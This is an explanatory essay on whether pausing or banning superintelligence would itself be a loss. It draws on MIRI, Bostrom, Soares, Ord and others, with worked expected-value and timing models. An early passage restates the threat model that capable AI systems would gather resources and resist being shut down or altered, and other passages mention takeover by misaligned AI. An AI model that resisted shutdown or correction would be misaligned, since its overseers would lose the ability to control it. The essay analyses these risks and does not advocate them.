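# Would Stopping AI Be a Good Outcome? The Argument That a Pause or Ban Is Itself Bad

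## What is being compared: a pause, a ban, and an AI catastrophe

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Some people who study it think a superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone, and they want governments to halt the work. Others take the same danger seriously but think a halt, especially a permanent one, would be bad in itself, though less bad than extinction.

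The fear comes from the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system has the goals its makers intended. Engineers don't write goals into a modern AI system. They train a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and networks with many different unintended goals could score well. A system able to carry out long and difficult projects will also tend to gather resources and resist being shut down or altered, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Engineers normally fix faults by trial and error, but they may not get a second attempt at aligning a system far more capable than they are. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond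 soon and aggressively.

An AI catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. It is one kind of existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential catastrophe arguably also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had.

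The call for a halt reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a forum debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and that nobody would defend the six-month pause as the letter described it. Some wanted a pause just before dangerous systems appear, and others wanted one that would last until a regulator was ready. Still others defended a total stop or no pause at all.

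MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that humans will lose control by default once anyone builds superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed with them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on how long people now alive should want to wait for it.

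### What would stop, and for how long

A pause halts advanced AI development until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. A ban prohibits it by law with no fixed end date. Either one becomes a permanent ban if nobody ever lifts it, whatever its drafters intended, so the wording of a law or treaty only partly determines whether it is permanent.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a "prohibition" that is really a pause, because it includes conditions for ending. The text, given by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban or even a moratorium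 "in the usual sense". But if either condition is never met, the prohibition would be permanent even though nobody chose a permanent ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the opposite case. Bostrom points out that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they apparently favour superintelligence in the end. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call staying at humanity's present level forever "a poor choice" and say that humanity's descendants should be free to explore the stars and build a civilisation there. They also doubt that a permanent halt is possible, since researchers would probably find much cheaper methods in time, or some rogue group would evade the rules. They want a ban to provide several decades in which biotechnology could make human researchers much more intelligent, perhaps intelligent enough to get alignment right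 on the first try. *Resources for Chapter 13*, from the same supplement, describes the time a ban would provide as "ultimately finite".

So the best-known advocates of a ban agree with its critics that a permanent one would be bad. They still disagree about how dangerous the alternative is, how likely a ban is to become permanent against its advocates' wishes, and how much would be lost during a long ban even if it does end.

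Few people in this argument want to stop all AI. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, was surprised to find a group that wanted to go back to before GPT-4. The 2023 letter stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The plans at the forum debate would have barred "frontier" models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. They would have either left smaller models and new uses of existing ones alone or put them under a regulator. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban would not have to take away modern chatbots or close down the self-driving car industry.

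How much a halt would sacrifice depends on its scope, because narrow systems for medicine or energy could still deliver part of what people hope for from AI. But the boundary between what a halt would stop and what it would allow is less clear than advocates suggest. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces, says "essentially all", and a system might meet Hardin's definition well before it meets the preamble's. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want also covers research into better algorithms, and it would affect ordinary AI users much less than ordinary AI researchers.

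### One twenty-year ban, three comparisons

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, says that many people who expect superintelligence see the future as all or nothing, depending entirely on whether alignment succeeds. That view leaves out a ban, under which humanity would neither lose control to AI nor gain what an aligned superintelligence could give. How good a ban looks depends on which outcome it is compared with.

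Suppose governments everywhere agree to ban the training of the most capable general AI systems, starting tomorrow, and lift the ban after exactly twenty years. Existing chatbots and narrow tools stay in use. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. At that rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during the ban.

If an AI catastrophe would otherwise have killed everyone in the next few years, this ban saves some eight billion people for the time being and preserves the chance for later generations to exist. The 1.2 billion deaths hardly count against it, since nearly all of those people would have died sooner without it.

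Compared instead with life as it is now, continued for twenty years, the ban is about as good or slightly worse. The same 1.2 billion people die either way. The ban adds the cost of policing computer chips and takes away whatever better models would have brought, though it also spares people some upheaval. I suspect nobody should base a considered verdict on this comparison, because keeping the world as it is now is not an option.

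Companies are now building more capable AI systems. Building superintelligence carries a transition risk, the one-time danger of catastrophe when it first arrives. A world without superintelligence also has a background risk, the danger of death or disaster that continues each year while advanced AI does not exist. Bostrom therefore rejects the idea that any available option is free of risk.

The same ban is a heavy loss compared with superintelligence that goes well. Many of the 1.2 billion might have lived if an aligned system had cured their diseases early in the period. Supporters of a halt can accept this. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, for example, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring a scale of abundance he thinks is impossible without it.

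The size of the loss depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do to people who already exist, twenty years is a large part of the time most of them have left. An impersonal view counts all the value an outcome contains, including the lives of people who may never be born, and on that view twenty years is a very small part of a future that could last for millions. The impersonal case for patience depends on the ban ending, however. In the discussion under Soares's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, a commenter argued that even five hundred years without AI would forfeit only a tiny share of the resources humanity could eventually reach. The person who replied agreed, but pointed out that Soares was writing about never building superintelligence.

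### A bad place to end up, or a bad thing to try for

"A ban would be bad" can be a judgement about an outcome or about a policy, and neither judgement implies the other. The first is that a world under a ban would be bad for humanity. The second is that campaigning for a ban, or enacting one that developers can evade, makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued mostly about policy. She predicted that a pause would push the least cautious researchers into countries outside it and into illegal laboratories. If she is right, a pause is dangerous to attempt even if life under a well-kept one would be pleasant. Alexander judges the outcome, and expects the future to be "short and grim" if AI never comes. He is still willing to consider a carefully designed pause, because a short one could improve the odds of AI going well without leaving the world permanently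 without it. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a low opinion of a permanent halt, yet they campaign for a ban.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, combined the two objections. He argued that a pause might drag on indefinitely, and would then either need increasingly harsh international pressure or collapse and release an overhang. An overhang is the hardware or methods that accumulate during a halt and allow a sudden jump in AI ability when it ends. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, complained to Alexander that he had treated continued AI development as the default. She wanted him to consider that alignment may never succeed, in which case people would stay alive for as long as the pause lasted.

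### Judging a ban without knowing whether AI would be fatal

Elmore's reply is hard to dispute if superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. Almost any world in which people survive with lives worth living would then be better, so a ban would be the better choice even if it left the world dull or poor. Critics who call a ban bad "though less bad than extinction" concede this. But it holds only if AI would be fatal, and governments have to decide without knowing whether it would be.

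Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe is worth 0, superintelligence that goes well is worth 100, and a successful ban, including everything that later comes of it, is worth 30. If AI is certain to be fatal, the choice is between 30 and 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, going ahead has an expected value of 50, which is better than the ban. The two options are equal at 70%. In general, if a ban is worth a fraction *b* of the good outcome, it is the better choice when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 − *b*. Someone who regards a twenty-year ban as a minor delay before a much safer attempt might set *b* at 0.95, and would then prefer the ban at any risk above 5%.

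MIRI's figure of more than 90% puts a ban ahead on the first set of numbers, but other estimates do not. MIRI itself quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50%. A Lawfare review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book calls its thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

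Whether to campaign for a ban also depends on how likely the campaign is to succeed and what happens if it fails. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80%, so that going ahead is worth 20 and a successful ban, at 30, is better. Suppose also that a campaign has a one-in-four chance of success, and that failure raises the danger to 90% by handing the lead to careless developers. The campaign is then worth a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 10, or 15, which is worse than going ahead. If failure leaves the danger at 80%, the campaign is worth 22.5, which is better than going ahead. If AI is certain to be fatal without a ban, a failed campaign can't make the outcome any worse on this scale, so even a slim chance of a ban is worth pursuing.

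Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that participants disagreed mostly about predictions rather than values. That is plausible for a debate in which, as Alexander reports, most people expected any pause to be temporary. It is less plausible for a permanent ban, because the 30 in the example is then a judgement about how much a surviving world without superintelligence is worth, which alignment research will not settle.

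## Never building superintelligence as a permanent loss

Someone who takes the impersonal view might value a permanent ban at far less than 30 out of 100, and perhaps at almost nothing. The argument is that most of the value the future could contain lies in the very long run, largely away from Earth, and that humans probably can't develop the technology to reach it without superintelligence. If both claims are true, a permanent ban gives up most of what humanity could ever achieve, even if everyone living under it is healthy and free.

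*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument for caring about the long run. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only extinction would lose all of that time.

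People under a permanent ban could go on living on Earth for the whole billion years, so Parfit's comparison does not count against a ban. Bostrom calculates that a billion people alive at a time would add up to at least 10¹⁶ lives over that period. The case against a ban comes from his larger figures. Biological humans who settled the reachable universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total, or 10³² lives of a century each. If most future minds ran on computers, his lower estimate is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. By that estimate, a billion comfortable years on Earth would contain one part in 10³⁶ of the lives that were possible.

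On those figures, survival alone secures very little of the future's potential value. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) contrasts the usual effort to prevent futures worth roughly nothing, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, with an effort to improve the futures in which people survive. People survive under a permanent ban, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's largest estimate would have to consider that future worth roughly nothing too.

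The second premise concerns what Bostrom calls technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum physically achievable. A mature civilisation could presumably settle other star systems using probes that copy themselves, redesign human biology, and run minds on computers. Someone who thinks a permanent ban forfeits all this has to believe that people could not get there without superintelligence, even in millions of years.

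### A catastrophe that leaves people alive

Bostrom had made room for such a loss ten years earlier. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted a permanent loss of potential as an existential disaster alongside extinction, and sorted such disasters into four kinds:

- A **bang** is a relatively sudden extinction.
- In a **crunch**, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a civilisation with abilities far beyond ours.
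- In a **shriek**, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

A misaligned superintelligence that kills everyone is a bang. Bostrom's example is a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator because somebody asked it to solve a mathematical problem. A permanent ban would be a crunch if it held back enough technology to keep humanity from ever becoming posthuman.

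One of his crunch scenarios comes close to what critics of a ban fear. A religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make its government impossible to overthrow, and stops technological progress for good. Bostrom cites *Brave New World* as the familiar version, and adds that other stable social arrangements might stop progress without a world government. At the time he thought crunches much less likely than bangs. But he wrote that people should look at them more closely if technological development slowed substantially, and a successful worldwide ban would be that kind of slowdown.

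Bostrom's 2012 paper replaced the four categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. This could happen through a collapse without recovery, endless cycles of collapse and rebuilding, or "plateauing", where progress levels off somewhere above where it is today. As an example of what might cause a plateau, he gives a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He considers stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction, though he expects a plateau to be less likely to hold over longer periods.

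In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He uses "humanity" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his explanation that he did not intend to leave out animals or humanity's successors.

It is less clear when a ban would meet Ord's definition. As long as people can repeal the law, humanity's potential is arguably intact, even if nobody ever repeals it. The catastrophe would come later, when repeal became impossible. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes definitions based on lost potential from definitions based on lost expected value, and a ban can be a catastrophe under one but not the other. Suppose AI would otherwise have destroyed humanity with 90% probability. A ban with an even chance of lasting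 forever might still raise the expected value of the future, because it leaves humanity a much better chance of a good outcome than one in ten. Passing that ban would not be a catastrophe in the expected-value sense, but if the ban lasted forever, humanity would still have lost its potential.

Calling a permanent ban an existential catastrophe therefore does not show that governments should avoid it. Bostrom allows that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial, for instance when it prevents a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

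### Counting a permanent ban as doom

People who discuss AI risk often give a "probability of doom", usually meaning the chance of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's or Ord's definition has a reason to count permanent stagnation as doom too, which can change whether a policy appears to raise or lower that probability.

Let *q* be the chance of a permanent ban, and *p* the chance of an AI catastrophe without one. The usual figure for doom is (1 − *q*)*p*. Counting the ban as doom adds *q*. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

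| Situation | Permanent ban (*q*) | Catastrophe if AI goes ahead (*p*) | Doom, usual sense | Doom, counting the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 10% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Strong push for a ban that never ends | 60% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Temporary halt that improves alignment | 10% | 20% | 18% | 28% |

The push for a permanent ban more than halves the chance of doom in the usual sense but sharply raises it in the wider sense, which also counts a permanent ban as doom. Whatever the numbers, making a permanent ban more likely raises the chance of doom in the wider sense, unless AI is certain to be fatal, in which case the chance stays the same. A temporary halt reduces the chance of doom in both senses if it makes AI safer without making a permanent ban much more likely.

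Estimates from different people may therefore not be comparable. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but his estimate covered all four of his categories and every cause, from asteroids to nanotechnology. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is for extinction by AI.

The wider count also has the obvious drawback of putting a world full of living people in the same category as a world with none. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", does the same. It tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome without an existential catastrophe, and a permanent ban fails that test just as extinction does. He offers it as a guide to priorities for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says it isn't an absolute principle. For anyone deciding whether to support a ban, separate probabilities for extinction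 and for a permanent loss that leaves people alive are more useful than one total.

### Why a long delay is cheap and an endless one is not

In *Astronomical Waste*, a paper addressed mainly to utilitarians, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so all the stars together could power 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom gives a more cautious estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more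 than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of never having such a civilisation matters more than building it quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause is tiny by comparison. Suppose the stars could support a civilisation for a billion years at a steady rate. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk that the civilisation never exists.

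Let *T* be the number of usable years, *p* the chance of success without waiting, and *g* the amount by which a delay of *d* years raises that chance. Going ahead now is worth *p* × *T*, and waiting is worth (*p* + *g*) × (*T* − *d*), so waiting is better whenever *d* is less than *gT*/(*p* + *g*). With a billion usable years, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% justifies a wait of up to ten million years, and raising it from 49% to 50% justifies up to twenty million. A twenty-year ban would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by two millionths of a percentage point.

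The steady rate is a simplification, and Bostrom suggests in a 2012 paper that it exaggerates how much is lost by starting late. He describes a delay of several million years as "brief". Nothing travels faster than light, so a young civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Some computing may also become more efficient as the universe cools, in which case the best plan could be to save energy for later anyway.

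A delay that never ends loses the whole of *T*. For someone who accepts this arithmetic, a one-percentage-point chance that a ban never ends is as bad as ten million years of waiting, and the length of a ban hardly matters so long as it ends. Such a person should worry very little about the twenty years in a twenty-year ban and much more about the danger that a later generation can't or won't lift it.

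If a permanent ban is worth only one part in 10³⁶ of the good outcome, building superintelligence is the better choice even at a 99% chance of catastrophe, because the remaining 1% chance of a universe full of flourishing minds outweighs the certain survival of everyone on Earth. Most supporters of a halt would reject that conclusion. By the same arithmetic, MIRI's estimate of the danger would not justify a truly permanent ban. Anyone who finds it monstrous to stake eight billion lives on a 1% chance has reason to doubt that value adds up the way the calculation assumes.

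### What Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the impersonal case. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online supplement to their book, they say they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible, before he decided that alignment would not come automatically with intelligence. He and Soares reject the choice between gambling now and never having the benefits, because they think humanity can take the time to do the job properly.

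Soares had set out the reasons in 2022 in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, written with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. He thinks the best future would probably look alien to people today, with new kinds of minds as friends and partners of humanity. He also thinks that permanently giving up superintelligence would be a catastrophically bad idea.

The essay divides futures into grades. A Strong Utopia realises at least 95% of the value that was possible. A Weak Utopia falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations. Several duller grades rank below these, and the dystopias come last. Soares then imagines that humans carry on forever without advanced AI or any radical increase in their own intelligence. He finds this so unrealistic that he has to suppose some outside power keeps blocking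 the technology, because otherwise he would assume that the world had collapsed into a permanent dictatorship.

Soares's main worry about this future is aliens, because he expects humans without superintelligence to lose any contest with them. If intelligent life arises easily, expanding civilisations will eventually take most of the available resources, so new species can appear only fairly early in the universe's history. Humanity seems to have appeared early, which he takes as weak to moderate evidence that aliens exist, probably more than 100 million light years away. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower humanity, a 30% chance that an AI which aliens failed to align does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe.

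Bensinger reports that if aliens don't interfere, however, Soares gives unaided humans about an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia. Multiplying by the 20% chance of keeping control gives about 16%, so the risk from aliens accounts for most of his pessimism. Soares warns that all these numbers are off the cuff, and the case for hostile aliens rests largely on the timing of life on one planet. His estimates suggest that, without alien interference, a world that never builds superintelligence could still become very good, though he believes it would fall drastically short of what a friendly superintelligence could achieve.

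### Could people get there by other means?

Soares's scenario excludes radical human enhancement as well as AI. A ban on AI could still allow enhancement, and he and Yudkowsky hope to use a ban to produce more intelligent researchers. A reader of the essay argued that people could raise human intelligence by a few points each generation and would surely reach the limits of physically possible technology within a million years. She expected this to happen long before humans met aliens, citing an estimate of 500 million years for the first meeting.

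Bensinger replied that the scenario probably allows mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, where it could run much faster than a brain. He agreed that humans would reach the limit of what they could invent well within a million years, but he thought this limit would be far lower than the one for a Jupiter-sized mind that could attend to millions of machines at once. This lower limit is a good reason to expect some loss, but not to expect that humanity would lose nearly everything. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives depends on running minds on computers, and those minds could in principle be uploaded humans, without anyone building a superintelligence.

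A ban that restricts the most powerful computers might block this route, because uploading would probably need enormous computing power. Uploading is also dangerous. Bostrom's shrieks include an uploaded person who repeatedly improves their own mind and then takes over the world. Enhancement can avoid the permanent loss only by creating minds far more capable than present humans, so it would bring back part of the transition risk.

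Narrow AI is safer but probably can't do as much. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to speed up medical work such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes today's systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous within a limited scope. Full artificial general intelligence would combine autonomy, generality and high capability, and he thinks this combination would let machines replace people wholesale. A probe that has to build a settlement around a distant star, years away from any human instruction, would seem to need all three. Narrow tools could therefore make life under a ban much better but still leave most of Bostrom's larger future out of reach.

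The benefits of superintelligence are uncertain. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the claim that it would solve problems such as climate change, and finds too little reason to believe that a system able to do so is close. This is a good reason not to make those problems worse now in the hope that a machine will fix them. It is a weaker objection to the impersonal case, because people would still lose a technology that is five hundred years away if they were never allowed to build it.

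The second premise is most convincing as the modest claim that unaided humans would probably progress more slowly and might stop at a lower level. There is only weak evidence that they could never settle other stars, given millions of years.

### Views on which little or nothing is lost

Bostrom's calculation assumes that value adds up across people, so that a billion good lives are worth a thousand times as much as a million. It also assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it happens. He thinks his result still holds if only a significant part of what is good adds up across people, or if people discount the future to some degree. The discount would have to be very small, though, because settling galaxies would take millions of years. At 1% a year, a life that begins in just a thousand years counts for about 1/23,000 as much as one that begins today.

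Many people also doubt that failing to create someone is a loss. Parents who decide against a third child haven't harmed the child they didn't have. If the same holds for 10⁵² potential people, a permanent ban harms none of them, and the loss falls on people who do exist. This reverses the earlier conclusion about time. For people alive today, a hundred-year ban is nearly the same as a permanent one, because almost all of them will die before the hundred years are up. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include most of the people now living, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now could count as an existential disaster. He left open whether to adopt that definition.

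Those who give priority to preventing suffering may doubt that the larger future is worth wanting, because settling the galaxies could multiply misery as well as happiness. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics from this standpoint, objects to the assumption that human control of the future is good and loss of control is bad. He says it isn't clear which carries the greater risk of astronomical suffering, and cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who puts the probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI at only 52%.

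Tomasik's estimate compares two futures that both contain advanced AI. A permanent ban would lead to a third, which someone with these priorities might well prefer, since a civilisation confined to Earth can't spread suffering across galaxies. Vinding, however, thinks it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, and believes other work is a better way to reduce the worst risks. A ban on AI also wouldn't end present suffering such as factory farming, which another reader of Soares's essay called the worst moral catastrophe humans have ever committed, apart from the rush to destroy the future.

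Others care most about the continuity of human life. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought ethics should rest on commitment to the human future as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, particular cultural traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. Bostrom infers that Adams would have strong reason to avoid an existential catastrophe, since it would end or drastically shrink the project. This is clearly right about extinction, but a ban is harder to judge in Adams's terms because it limits the search for knowledge while leaving families, traditions and most of science in place. A future run by minds with no connection to today's people could disrupt the project more than a ban would, even if those minds were happy.

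Bostrom's definition counts from the start against the preference that people remain recognisably human. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that began on Earth, and he suggests that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone with this preference could support a ban in order to rule out that transformation.

Bostrom's answer doesn't require anyone to share his values. People today may be badly mistaken about what is worth wanting, so it makes sense to keep as many options as possible open for descendants who understand more. That is a reason to oppose an irreversible ban, but it is an equally good reason not to build a superintelligence that nobody could correct, and it favours a halt that later generations can end.

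## What waiting costs people alive today

Later generations could end a halt to AI, but that would not help people who die before then. On a person-affecting view, those people are the main reason to think a long ban would be bad. In his paper on timing, Bostrom responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He argues that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. An aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills 170,000 people each day.

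Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents sometimes make. A patient with advanced heart disease may have only months to live, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal attack. An operation could kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on how dangerous it is, whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, and how much she values the later years. Bostrom uses models to weigh the same factors for the whole population.

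However, a patient agrees to her own operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he finds a bit much, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure.

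The consent objection is a good argument against letting a few companies decide for everyone, but a weaker argument for a ban, because people who will die during a ban haven't consented to that either. Supporters of a ban can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. But a ban also stops other people from looking for a cure, which is like physically preventing a surgeon from operating. That could still be justified if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital.

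### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live about 40 more years without superintelligence, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if superintelligence were launched, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Anyone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

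Let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general version also allows for a change in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better if

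*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life also became twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%, but the 97% threshold only to about 99%, because the extra centuries already account for nearly all the gain.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that delay would let people die who could have been saved, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people." If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, this is plainly right, and patients lose nothing by waiting. But if the chance is 95%, which is within MIRI's range of "upward of 90%", launching would still give people an average of 70 more years of life instead of 40. Someone with that estimate needs another reason not to launch, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's view that humanity can wait and build superintelligence more safely.

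The threshold also stays high when few people benefit. Suppose a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left everyone else with 40. The few very long lives would raise the average to 176 years, so launching would still increase life expectancy at any risk below 77%.

Critics have turned this feature into an objection. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill, so in the model a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. An offer to kill 97% of people today so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years would therefore pass the test, because it averages 42 years per person, slightly more than 40. Most people would find that offer monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because the offer would leave about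 240 million people who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody.

Bostrom replied, in online discussion of the paper, that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that actively killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were the same. Someone who cares about equality could also object to the swap because the survivors would end up with much more than the dead, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble.

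These answers explain how a person could refuse the swap without refusing the gamble. But they don't address the point about descendants, and launching a system that will probably kill everyone is much worse than allowing technology to advance. I think the swap is a strong reason not to judge a launch by average lifespan alone. The model also treats a catastrophe as no worse than death. If a badly aligned AI, or an AI that obeyed a few cruel people, could keep others alive in misery, the acceptable risk would be lower.

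### How long to wait

A patient who won't accept surgery today might accept it in five years, when it is safer. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety research reduces the danger by a constant proportion each year, while people continue to die at a constant rate. The number of years they should wait, if they want to live as long as possible on average, is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

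The symbols have these meanings:

- *t*\* is the best number of years to wait before launching.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and the risk after *t* years is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*).
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 0.025.
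- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

The formula comes from adding up the years a person can expect to live if the launch happens at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the expected number of years before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that would follow. Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the best launch date.

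If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Then *r* is about 0.105, and the quantity in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Launching immediately would give people 700 years on average, and waiting would raise that to about 910.

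Another year's delay would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four in five of them would have lived very long lives if the launch had gone ahead. The gain and the loss are about equal, so under the model there is no reason to wait longer.

This balance occurs when the remaining risk is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk was. A higher initial risk therefore means a longer wait, but the risk at launch is the same. The table applies the formula to two initial risks.

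| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 31 years | 50% or 69% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 21 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

The best wait is short when safety improves very quickly, because the danger is soon small. It can also be short when safety hardly improves at all, because waiting then achieves little while people keep dying. If the initial risk is above 97% and nothing can reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

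Someone who starts at 95% and expects the risk to fall by 10% a year should want a halt of about fifteen years, even on a purely person-affecting view. That is not far from the several decades that Yudkowsky and Soares hope a ban would provide, but the risk at launch would still be about 19%, which would appall them. Bostrom's more detailed models favour a short pause once a capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself.

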